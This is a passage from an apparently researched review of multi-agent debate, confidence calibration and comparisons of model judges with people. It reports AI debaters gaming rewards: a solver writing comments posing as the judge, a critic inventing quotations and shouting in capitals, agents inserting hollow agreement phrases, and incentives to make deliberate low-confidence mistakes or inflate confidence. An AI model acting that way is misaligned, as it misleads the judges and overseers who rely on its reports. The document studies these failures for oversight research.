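Most of the other gains were smaller. Across all 16 combinations of partner model, benchmark and type of confidence, Platt scaling raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average and slightly lowered it in three cases. When the same two models stated their confidence themselves, accuracy on MMLU was 0.834 with scaling and 0.829 without. On a set of mathematics problems, scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.025, but accuracy only rose from 0.784 to 0.785. Calibration can improve the final choice only by changing which of two disagreeing models has the higher score, or by changing the discussion beforehand.

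The models may also misread each other's confidence scores. In one published debate about crops in ancient China, GPT-4o-mini deferred to its partner's "high confidence score of 92", although the partner's score had never been above 85. The method also needs questions that resemble the new ones and have known answers. Lin and Hooi used 1,000 such questions for most benchmarks, which nobody would have for the questions that debate is meant to settle.

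### Rewarding models for accuracy and calibration

Zhu and colleagues train models to report better confidence. In their study, five copies of one small model debate for five rounds. Their argument for sharing confidence starts from a simple model of debate in which agents count one another's answers, which on average doesn't move the group towards the truth. If two of five answers are right, the right answer gets 40% of the weight, the same share it had before the count.

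Suppose two agents give the right answer and three give a wrong one, and agents weight each answer by its confidence. If the right answers have a confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.5, the right answer gets 1.6 of a total weight of 3.1, or 52%. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in this model, the expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds whenever confidence is positively correlated with correctness. If the two confidence levels are swapped, the right answer's share drops to 29%. If every agent reports full confidence, the share is 40%, the same as without weighting.

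The training reward therefore has two parts:

reward = *λ*₁*z* + *λ*₂[*z* log *w* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *w*)]

Here *z* is 1 if the agent's answer is correct and 0 if not, and *w* is its stated confidence, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The second part also has a scaling factor. The expression in brackets is the logarithmic score, so for any given answer the agent earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. It gains nothing when others adopt its answer.

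Training cut the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.153 for the Qwen model and from 0.257 to 0.167 for the Llama model, but both were still miscalibrated. The reported Brier scores improved far more, from 0.212 to 0.046 for Qwen, but the 0.046 is suspect. Given the accuracy and AUROC reported with it, an ordinary Brier score on the same answers could not be below about 0.052.

The table shows percent accuracy on the six benchmarks, first for Qwen and then for Llama. In the last two columns, the researchers also start the debate with a set of answers chosen for variety from ten candidates.

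| Benchmark | Majority vote, no debate | Ordinary debate | Trained for accuracy only | Trained for accuracy and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 / 87.0 | 84.7 / 85.0 | 89.3 / 89.1 | 93.2 / 89.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8 / 71.8 | 72.7 / 68.8 | 77.6 / 74.7 | 82.8 / 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 76.2 / 68.6 | 69.8 / 66.7 | 77.7 / 67.7 | 78.1 / 68.8 |
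| MMLU | 76.4 / 71.1 | 72.7 / 68.0 | 75.2 / 70.0 | 76.9 / 71.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.5 / 29.0 | 33.9 / 31.6 | 35.3 / 35.0 | 36.1 / 35.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.0 / 83.2 | 88.2 / 80.2 | 88.9 / 83.2 | 89.0 / 85.4 |

Ordinary debate did worse than a simple vote in nine of the twelve comparisons. The full method beat the vote in all twelve, but only part of that gain comes from confidence. The calibration reward added an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama compared with training for accuracy alone. The gain held on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not in the training data, though it was less than a point on GPQA.

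Agents gamed even this cooperative reward to some extent. They stopped engaging with each other and submitted bare answers, so Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". But a model could also learn to insert these phrases without engaging with the other agents.

Adding the two rewards together also risks encouraging deliberate mistakes. An agent that knowingly gives a wrong answer with almost no confidence is perfectly calibrated and loses almost nothing on the logarithmic score. With both weights set to 1, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 from an honest attempt and about 0 from a deliberate mistake. Zhu and colleagues used weights of 10 for correctness and 3 for confidence. Taken at face value, these weights make deliberate mistakes worthwhile only when the chance of success is below about 9%.

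*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by separating the rewards. The agents work in sequence, and each gives the next its answer and a probability that the answer is correct. The reward for correctness trains only the reasoning and answer text. A second reward, 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is the outcome and *c* the confidence, trains only the passage where the agent assesses its own reliability. An agent therefore can't improve its calibration score by choosing an answer whose correctness is easier to predict, and it gets no reward when the next agent believes it. The method improved both accuracy and calibration in three arrangements of agents, including one in which an agent reviews another's answer.

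### Confidence, a vote or a judge

A system can also count votes without using stated confidence, or ask a judge to assess the arguments. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared such rules in debates among three, five and seven agents, using 100 questions from each of four datasets and running every setting five times.

- **Stated confidence.** Agents rate their confidence from 1 to 5 in each of five rounds, and the answer with the highest average rating wins.
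- **Majority.** The debate ends as soon as more than half of the agents agree at the end of a round.
- **Entropy of positions.** The debate ends once the answers are concentrated enough, and the most common one wins.
- **Judge.** GPT-5-mini scores each argument from 0 to 5 on eight qualities: factual grounding, logical structure, evidence, clarity, relevance of the premises, sufficiency of the premises, handling of counterarguments, and specificity. The answer whose supporters have the highest average total wins if it leads in both of the first two rounds. Otherwise the majority decides. If all agents agree after the first round, the system skips the judge.

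Entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

*H* = −Σ *p*_i log₂ *p*_i

where *p*_i is the share of agents that give answer *i*. The debate stops when *H* falls below *H*_max(1 − e^(−0.14*n*)), where *n* is the number of agents and *H*_max is the entropy when all possible answers are equally common. With four options and three agents, the threshold is 0.69. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues until all three agree. With seven agents the threshold is 1.25, and a four-to-three split, at 0.99, is enough to stop.

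The table gives accuracy on MMLU with five agents, in percent.

| Debaters | One agent alone | Stated confidence | Majority | Entropy | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 55.0 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Mixture of these three | – | 72.8 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

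Stated confidence was slightly less accurate than the majority for every group except GPT-5-mini. It also required more computation because it never ends a debate early. The Qwen agents wrote about six times as much text under this rule as under the majority rule. Entropy did best with seven agents on a harder test with ten options per question, where it beat the majority for all four groups of small models by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

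The judge made a large difference only for Phi-4-mini, the weakest debater, where it scored 8.4 points higher than the majority. Elsewhere in the table its advantage was at most 1.2 points, less than the usual variation between runs. On contract questions and multi-step reasoning, it helped only in some settings.

Much of the gain for Phi-4-mini probably comes from the judge's own ability to answer the questions. GPT-5-mini answers 90.8% of them correctly by itself, so asking it directly would work far better than having it judge Phi-4-mini's debates. When the debaters were as strong as the judge, its verdicts added almost nothing. A stronger judge doesn't always help much either, as GPT-5-mini had a similar advantage over Llama but improved its result by only 0.4 points. The judge can only choose among answers that the agents propose, and it cannot change the outcome when they all agree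 at the start. The experiment would need a judge no stronger than the debaters to separate the benefit of reading the arguments from the judge's own ability.

### A weaker judge and a stronger critic

In debate for supervision, by contrast, the judge is weaker than the models it assesses. Elasky and colleagues tested whether such a judge can label solutions accurately enough for the labels to serve as a training reward. The proposer, which writes the solution, and the critic are copies of the same stronger model. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution. In the simplest comparison condition, the judge sees only the solution.

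Their main measure is macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions and so penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The original paper covered programming problems and logic puzzles. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics.

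| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
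| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

On logic and code, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. A simpler judge prompt halved one of the large gains, for the bigger Qwen pair on code, to 7.3 points. The critic mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

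On mathematics, the measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by more than six points but was no better than showing the judge the solution alone. The proposer's defence had made the judge worse, and the critic only offset that effect.

The two failures are consistent with Elasky and colleagues' condition that the critic must outperform the unaided judge and the judge must check the critic's claims. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In the three successful pairings, the judge's final macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. Letting the debaters reply to each other after their opening statements made no measurable difference.

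The successful judges may not have been checking very carefully. In the later post, the judge from the bigger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concede that much of the benefit may come from judges "rubber stamping" a better critic, although questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too. The paper's checking rates, 78% to 100% in the successful pairings, cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what judges did when the critic misled them.

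A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, and that a critic free to agree is a grading aid rather than an adversary. The authors responded to the first point by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code and by about 11 for both pairs on logic. They accepted the second point. Their critic is not rewarded for winning, so the judge's willingness to follow it did little harm, but a critic with a reason to mislead could exploit that willingness.

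### Training debaters on a judge's verdicts

In a 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model based on Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The solver and critic split the reward according to its verdicts.

The study compares debate with training in which the same judge assesses the solver without a critic. Training on the correct answers, which neither method used, provides an upper reference point.

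| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising after accuracy peaked, while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and so did the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In a field without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more than the two extra points.

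Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments as if it were the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver in debate did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts.

Some of the stability may come from slower learning. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The comparison also rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with correct answers.

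The critic also exploited the judge. In early trials without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution and put its accusations in bold and capital letters, and the judge often accepted them. A rebuttal from the solver made this judge more reliable, although the solver also used capitals.

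A separate test suggests why a critic might bluff. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Recognizing that a solution is wrong is evidently easier for the critic than convincing this judge of it.

Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues measured the debaters' stated confidence. Their debaters argued for their positions without giving probabilities. The emphatic style of Kenton and colleagues' critic suggests that debate training can encourage overstatement, but the study reports no Brier score or calibration curve to show how far the critic's expressed certainty exceeded its belief.

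### Calibration in cooperation and in contests

Studies in which models share confidence give them different goals from studies that train them on verdicts. The confidence-sharing systems are cooperative, and an agent does not gain when its own answer wins. ConfMAD's models receive no reward, and Zhu and colleagues' agents get the best score available for a doubtful answer by reporting low confidence in it. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier work on confidence generally assumes such cooperation. In a contest, a debater that reports low confidence may lose the verdict, and the theory of inflated reports then applies.

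Kenton and colleagues' critic shows how a reward for winning can override cooperative behaviour. Its standard prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to find the strongest evidence against every solution. Once a critic objects to almost everything, the judge can no longer use its objections to tell whether a solution is wrong. The reward could also override bad instructions, since solvers told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems properly.

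An instruction is easier to override than a habit learned in training, so this doesn't prove that trained calibration would disappear too. None of these studies took a model that had learned calibration in cooperation and then rewarded it for winning. *The Confidence Game* (2026) comes closer. It studies an AI agent that reports its confidence to a user, who decides whether to delegate a task. On real tasks, strategic incentives made the agent's reports less calibrated and less informative. But the agent had no opponent, and neither did the models in the earlier experiments that rewarded models for their reports.

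Platt scaling would not protect a judge from such a change. Under the curve with *A* = 2 and *B* = −1.2, a debater that usually reports 90% gets a corrected score of 65%. If it learns that higher scores win, it can report 100% every time and get 69%. Refitting the curve would then give every claim the same score, the debater's average accuracy, so the judge could no longer use the scores to tell which claims are more likely to be wrong.

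Fan and colleagues' separation of rewards might work better. In a debate, the reward for winning could train only the argument, while a proper scoring rule trained only the stated probability. This resembles Lovén and colleagues' proposal to have a separate model report confidence, except that one model would do both jobs. Scoring the probability would still require known outcomes, and both kinds of training would change the same model, so habits learned in arguing could affect the probability it states. The model could also still exaggerate in its argument, using "clearly" or a line in capitals while honestly reporting 65%.

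## Comparisons with human judges

In the training studies, researchers could check their judges against correct solutions. When there is no answer key, researchers often compare a model judge with people instead, so they need to know how well people agree with one another and how often people are right.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a model each read the same 100 debates about medical claims and decide whether to accept each claim.

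| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Person rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree in 80 debates. However, two judges who each accepted 80% of the claims at random would agree in 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's *κ*, the statistic used earlier for labels on single citations, corrects for this:

*κ* = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

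If each judge had accepted half of the claims and the two had still agreed in 80 debates, chance agreement would be 50% and *κ* would be 0.6.

A *κ* of 0.6 between a judge model and a person is poor if two people reach 0.9 on the same debates, but as good as can be expected if two people also reach 0.6. A validation study therefore needs several annotators for each item. When judges give scores instead of verdicts, researchers often use a weighted *κ*, which treats scores of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

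### High correlation with poor agreement

A model's scores can rise and fall with people's scores without matching them. If people give four speeches 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the model gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1. But the scores never agree, and the unweighted *κ* is −0.23, worse than chance. If a speech needed at least a 4 to pass, people would pass two speeches and the model only one.

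Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 models and three trained annotators score 1,994 answers against reference answers. The annotators' average *κ* with one another was 0.801. The first test required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models passed. The second required a *κ* no more than one standard deviation below the annotators' own, and 27 models passed. GPT-4o passed the first test with a correlation of 0.818 but failed the second with a *κ* of 0.728.

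Correlation can hide a constant error, though it mostly did not in Han and colleagues' experiment. They give a hypothetical example of a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a *κ* of only 0.45. None of their real judges had such a large gap, and *κ* ranged from 0.709 to 0.813 among the 36 with high correlations. A stricter correlation cutoff would have picked the same 27 models as *κ* did, since all of them had correlations of at least 0.826 and no other model exceeded 0.823.

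Four models agreed with the annotators noticeably more than the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues suggest that these models may be more reliable than individual people, or may miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. Greater reliability alone could produce this result. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, but a judge that is always right agrees with each of them on 90%.

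A model that passes this test could still judge debates poorly, because all these judges had a reference answer, while a debate judge has only the speeches.

### Replacing an annotator with a model

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human judges on 631 opening speeches, each supporting a position such as "We should further exploit genetic engineering". Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced the rest. Fifteen annotators rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it opened the case.

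To test whether a model could stand in for a person, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Find two annotators who rated at least 50 of the same speeches, and calculate their weighted *κ*.
2. Replace the first annotator's scores with the model's and calculate *κ* again.
3. Restore the first annotator and replace the second.
4. Average the results over all such pairs, and compare the model's average with the human one.

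Several models did as well as people, and Qwen-2.5-72B did better. But the test is easy to pass when annotators disagree a lot. The results are also noisy because each pair had few speeches in common.

The researchers therefore also compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human score. They used Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of pairs of speeches in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. Four speeches form six pairs, so if the model reverses one pair, *τ* is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. They used a version that allows for ties.

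The models sometimes ranked differently on the two measures. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher *κ* than Llama-3.1-70B but a lower *τ*. The smaller model's scores were distributed more like human scores, which helps *κ*, while the larger model was better at telling which speeches people preferred.

The stronger models also gave lower scores, mainly to machine-made speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts an average of about 4, as the annotators did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging fifteen annotators may smooth out extreme human scores. That can explain why single speeches rarely get an extreme average, but not the difference of almost two points, because averaging annotators' scores cannot raise the average for a whole group of speeches. The models may instead be harsher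 on weak speeches.

A judge model that scores more harshly than people could still pick the same debate winner if it was equally harsh to both sides. It would disagree with people about which speeches reach a fixed score. These ratings don't measure truth, because the speeches are about what should be done, and a persuasive speech for a bad policy can deserve a 5.

### Models that agree with one another

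Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, tested whether consensus among model judges can substitute for human labels. They used a competition in which debating systems answered a simulated opponent using retrieved arguments. The organisers' annotators decided whether each response met four standards: Quantity (the right amount of information), Quality (truthful and supported), Relation (relevant) and Manner (clear). Six models judged the same responses: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

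The models agreed with one another far more than with the official labels. The average correlation was 0.844 between the scores of the two Claude models and 0.772 between those of the two GPT models. But on Quality, only 15% to 18% of the responses that a model approved met the official standard, compared with about 24% of all responses. When results were averaged over the four standards, none of the six models beat a baseline that apparently approved everything.

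A whole panel of judge models can miss the same fault. In one exchange, the simulated opponent argued that the Earth is round, and the debating system added more evidence for this claim when it should have challenged it. All six models passed the response on all four standards, although the annotators had failed it on every one.

The official Quality labels may also measure something narrower than the model judges assessed, which could explain part of the disagreement. The organisers' own simple debating system met the Quality standard in every response and supplied about half of all the responses that met it, while GPT-4.1 met it in only 17% of its responses. The model judges, however, preferred the language-model debaters to the simple system.

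Miyaguchi and Johnston also tried to estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. For Quality, the estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.224 with the judges' official results, or 0.286 when the method accounted for similarity between related models. Like other audits without labels, the method can give less weight to repeated judgments, but it cannot add information that none of the judges has.

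### Confidence as well as verdicts

Two judges can agree on every verdict and still differ in calibration. Suppose a person and a model reach the same verdicts in 100 debates and are right in 70. The person always reports 70% confidence and the model always reports 90%. Their *κ* is 1, but the person's Brier score is 0.21 and the model's is 0.25, no better than always reporting 50%. A comparison should therefore include a calibration curve for each judge, showing how often its verdicts are right at each level of confidence.

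*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) measured how debate and consultancy changed human judges' calibration. The judges assessed 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of vaccines and masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable and misleading sources. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies, the judges gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of argument.

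| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Both groups began with Brier scores slightly worse than 0.25, the score for always reporting 50%. Their scores improved to below 0.25 after debate and worsened to well above it after consultancy. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. Some also reported confidence below 40% in the answer they had just chosen, so the ambiguity of such confidence scales may have affected their Brier scores.

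Most of the harm in consultancy came from consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Judges who were right at first kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued against it. For judges with mainstream views, the figure was 39.5%. When those judges started wrong and stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0 points after consultancy and 9.9 after debate.

Judges were not randomly assigned to consultancy or debate, a flaw that favours debate. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These judges also had more practice by then. The similar starting scores suggest that they didn't know more about the claims, but they may have been better at following an argument.

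### People before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues assigned each of 507 people to one condition and one question. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. This sorted participants by whether their general belief was correct.

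The participant then chose between two statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and gave up. After stating their confidence in the answer, the participant either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, then answered again. Some then discussed the question with others and answered a third time.

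| Condition | Accuracy at each stage (%) | Average confidence at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 → 48.8 | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Debate | 41.3 → 57.6 | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6 → 58.4 | 53.1 → 57.1 |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0 → 63.0 → 62.2 | 56.3 → 65.8 → 71.1 |
| Debate, then discussion with two model judges | 50.5 → 54.3 → 57.1 | 63.5 → 71.1 → 76.1 |

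Debate produced the only gain in the table that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. It changed 20.7% of answers from wrong to right and 4.4% from right to wrong. In consultancy, the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out. People with a mistaken general belief gained the most from debate, with their accuracy rising from 20.0% to 44.4%.

The gain looks large partly because the debate group started so low. With only 92 people and a final accuracy of 57.6%, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so this group alone doesn't prove that people do better than guessing after a debate. The 8.8-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when the researchers add people who read a debate before a group discussion, which brings accuracy after the debate to 61.3%.

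Confidence rose along with accuracy after debates, but it also rose by 16 points in consultancy, where accuracy fell. Discussion among people raised confidence by more than five points without improving accuracy. Rising confidence is therefore weak evidence that a judge has learned anything.

The level of confidence was more useful. In the combined group, people who reported at least 75 after the debate were right 74.0% of the time, and those who reported at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time. The most confident people were more accurate than average, but less accurate than their reported confidence. Weighting votes by confidence also seemed to help. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of groups and a weighted vote in 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

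### Model judges in the same experiment

Models already knew many of the facts, so Carro and colleagues used prompts to give them general beliefs. They instructed the model to hold the correct belief in some runs, the mistaken one in others, and neither in the rest. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate, along with confidence for the judges given a mistaken belief.

| Judge | No added belief (%) | Correct belief (%) | Mistaken belief (%) | Confidence with mistaken belief |
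|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 82.8 → 79.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 77.2 → 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 86.6 → 83.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 | 95.8 → 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 | 94.3 → 87.8 |

The results differ by model, although the paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate. Without an added belief, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy. With an added mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected some of their errors, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate.

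Three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B) lost accuracy after debates when they had no added belief, though the loss was statistically significant only for Gemma. The order of the arguments had a large effect. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

The clearest contrast in confidence comes from the mixed discussions, in which each person discussed a debate with two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. One judge had the correct general belief and the other had the mistaken one.

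| Judges in the mixed discussions | Accuracy before, after debate, after discussion (%) | Confidence, first and last |
|---|---|---|
| People with a correct belief | 64.9 → 66.7 → 70.2 | 65.9 → 78.5 |
| People with a mistaken belief | 33.3 → 39.6 → 41.7 | 60.5 → 73.2 |
| Models given a correct belief | 83.7 → 98.8 → 88.4 | 84 to 89 throughout |
| Models given a mistaken belief | 22.1 → 32.6 → 24.4 | 84 to 89 throughout |

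People's confidence rose with their accuracy at each stage, although none of the accuracy gains was statistically significant. The two models' confidence stayed between 84 and 89 whether nearly all of their answers were right or fewer than a third were. People were overconfident too. Those with a mistaken belief ended with an average confidence of 73 but were right only 42% of the time.

The models were following an instruction to argue from a perspective, while people held their beliefs sincerely, and this difference may explain much of the models' misplaced confidence. The instruction did tell the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, but a model could still interpret it as a request to stay in character. When the proprietary models were not given a belief, their average confidence was much closer to their accuracy. After debates, GPT-5.2 reported an average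 confidence of 87.1 and was right 90.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 reported 84.7 and was right 78.9% of the time.

Other results from panels of model judges, mostly copies of Claude Sonnet 4, also suggest that the added belief influenced the judges. After a debate, they were about 10 points more confident in an answer that fitted the added belief than in one that didn't, while being correct added only 3.5 points. Judges with a mistaken belief therefore tended to be less confident in right answers than in wrong ones. A system that kept only their most confident verdicts would have discarded most of the corrections.

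For the models named here, all from 2025 or earlier, these findings show that a false premise in the prompt can make a judge's confidence diverge from its accuracy. Anyone using a newer model as a judge could repeat the test on it.

### Agreement with people and agreement with known answers

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the claims that people had judged. After debates, it was right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1%. It agreed with the human verdict in 67.9% of cases. Because each claim is either true or false, these three numbers determine roughly what happened in every hundred sessions:

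| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 54 | 16 |
| Model wrong | 16 | 14 |

A study that measured only agreement would count the 14 shared mistakes as successes and the 16 verdicts where the model was right and the person was wrong as failures. Two judges with this accuracy and unrelated errors would agree in only 58% of sessions, so the person and the model tended to make mistakes on the same claims.

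The researchers then gave GPT-4o a persona with the background and pandemic beliefs of a human participant. Its accuracy after debates rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, but its agreement with people fell slightly to 66.1%, so measuring agreement alone would have missed the improvement. By the same arithmetic, the model and the person were both wrong in about 9 of every hundred sessions, only the model was right in about 21, and only the person was right in about 13.

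In consultancies, the persona raised agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%, but people were right only 60.0% of the time. A model that imitated them perfectly would make the same mistakes, including those caused by a misleading consultant.

### How people treat confident mistakes

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues studied how people assess witnesses who make mistakes. Confident witnesses seemed more credible at first, but an error did more damage to a witness who had been confident about the mistaken detail than to one who had been unsure of it. After the error, the less confident witness could seem more credible. The researchers concluded that people try to work out whether a speaker's confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

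Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* that people gave low credibility to confident advisers who were wrong, if they learned how accurate the advisers had been. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less willing to pay for an adviser's record when the adviser sounded more confident, which is when checking would have been most useful.

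In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing information, so the judge doesn't have to look for it. Tenney and colleagues' results support the earlier suggestion that overstating confidence can then make the judge trust a debater less. This loss of trust depends on the opponent finding the error. A judge who hears only a consultant, or a debate in which the opponent misses the flaw, is more like the people who had no record to consult.

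Human judges also face more persuasive speakers than they used to. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Their results are about persuasion in general, not whether people believe false claims. An equally persuasive opponent might cancel the effect. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, making both debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. But when only one side is very persuasive, or the truth is harder to argue for, human verdicts are a less reliable standard for evaluating model judges.

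### A study that would measure both

A validation study could compare a model judge's verdicts with human judges' verdicts and with the correct answers in the same debates. The questions need answers that the researchers know but that the human judges could not remember and the models could not have learned in training, such as facts from private documents or events after the models' training. Otherwise, a model might seem to judge arguments well when it is only reproducing facts from its training data.

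Several people and the model would judge each debate separately. Before and after the debate, each judge would divide 100% probability between the two answers, as Michael and colleagues' judges did. The researchers would randomly assign people to a debate, a consultancy or no argument.

| What the study measures | Comparison with people | Comparison with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | *κ* between the model and each person, next to *κ* between people | Accuracy of the model and of people |
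| Probabilities | Rank correlation with the average human probability | Brier scores and calibration curves for both |
| Response to stated confidence | How far each judge moves when a debater says 90% instead of 60% | Whether the move brings the judge closer to the truth |

For the last row, the researchers would set the stated confidence at random, as in the audit for debates. A model that responds to confidence exactly as people do would pass the comparison with people. But if higher stated confidence makes both the model and people less accurate, the model has learned a human weakness that its designers should not try to preserve.

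The study would have to be fairly large. With 400 debates and an accuracy near 70%, each judge's measured accuracy would be uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way. When both judges evaluate the same debates, the comparison depends only on the debates where they disagree. If they disagree in 32% of debates, as in Rahman and colleagues' study, their accuracies would have to differ by about 5.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

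The researchers should also report results separately for easy and hard questions. People and the model might agree mostly because both are right on the easy questions, but share many mistakes on the hard ones. In that case, their agreement on a question that nobody can check would be weak evidence that either is right.
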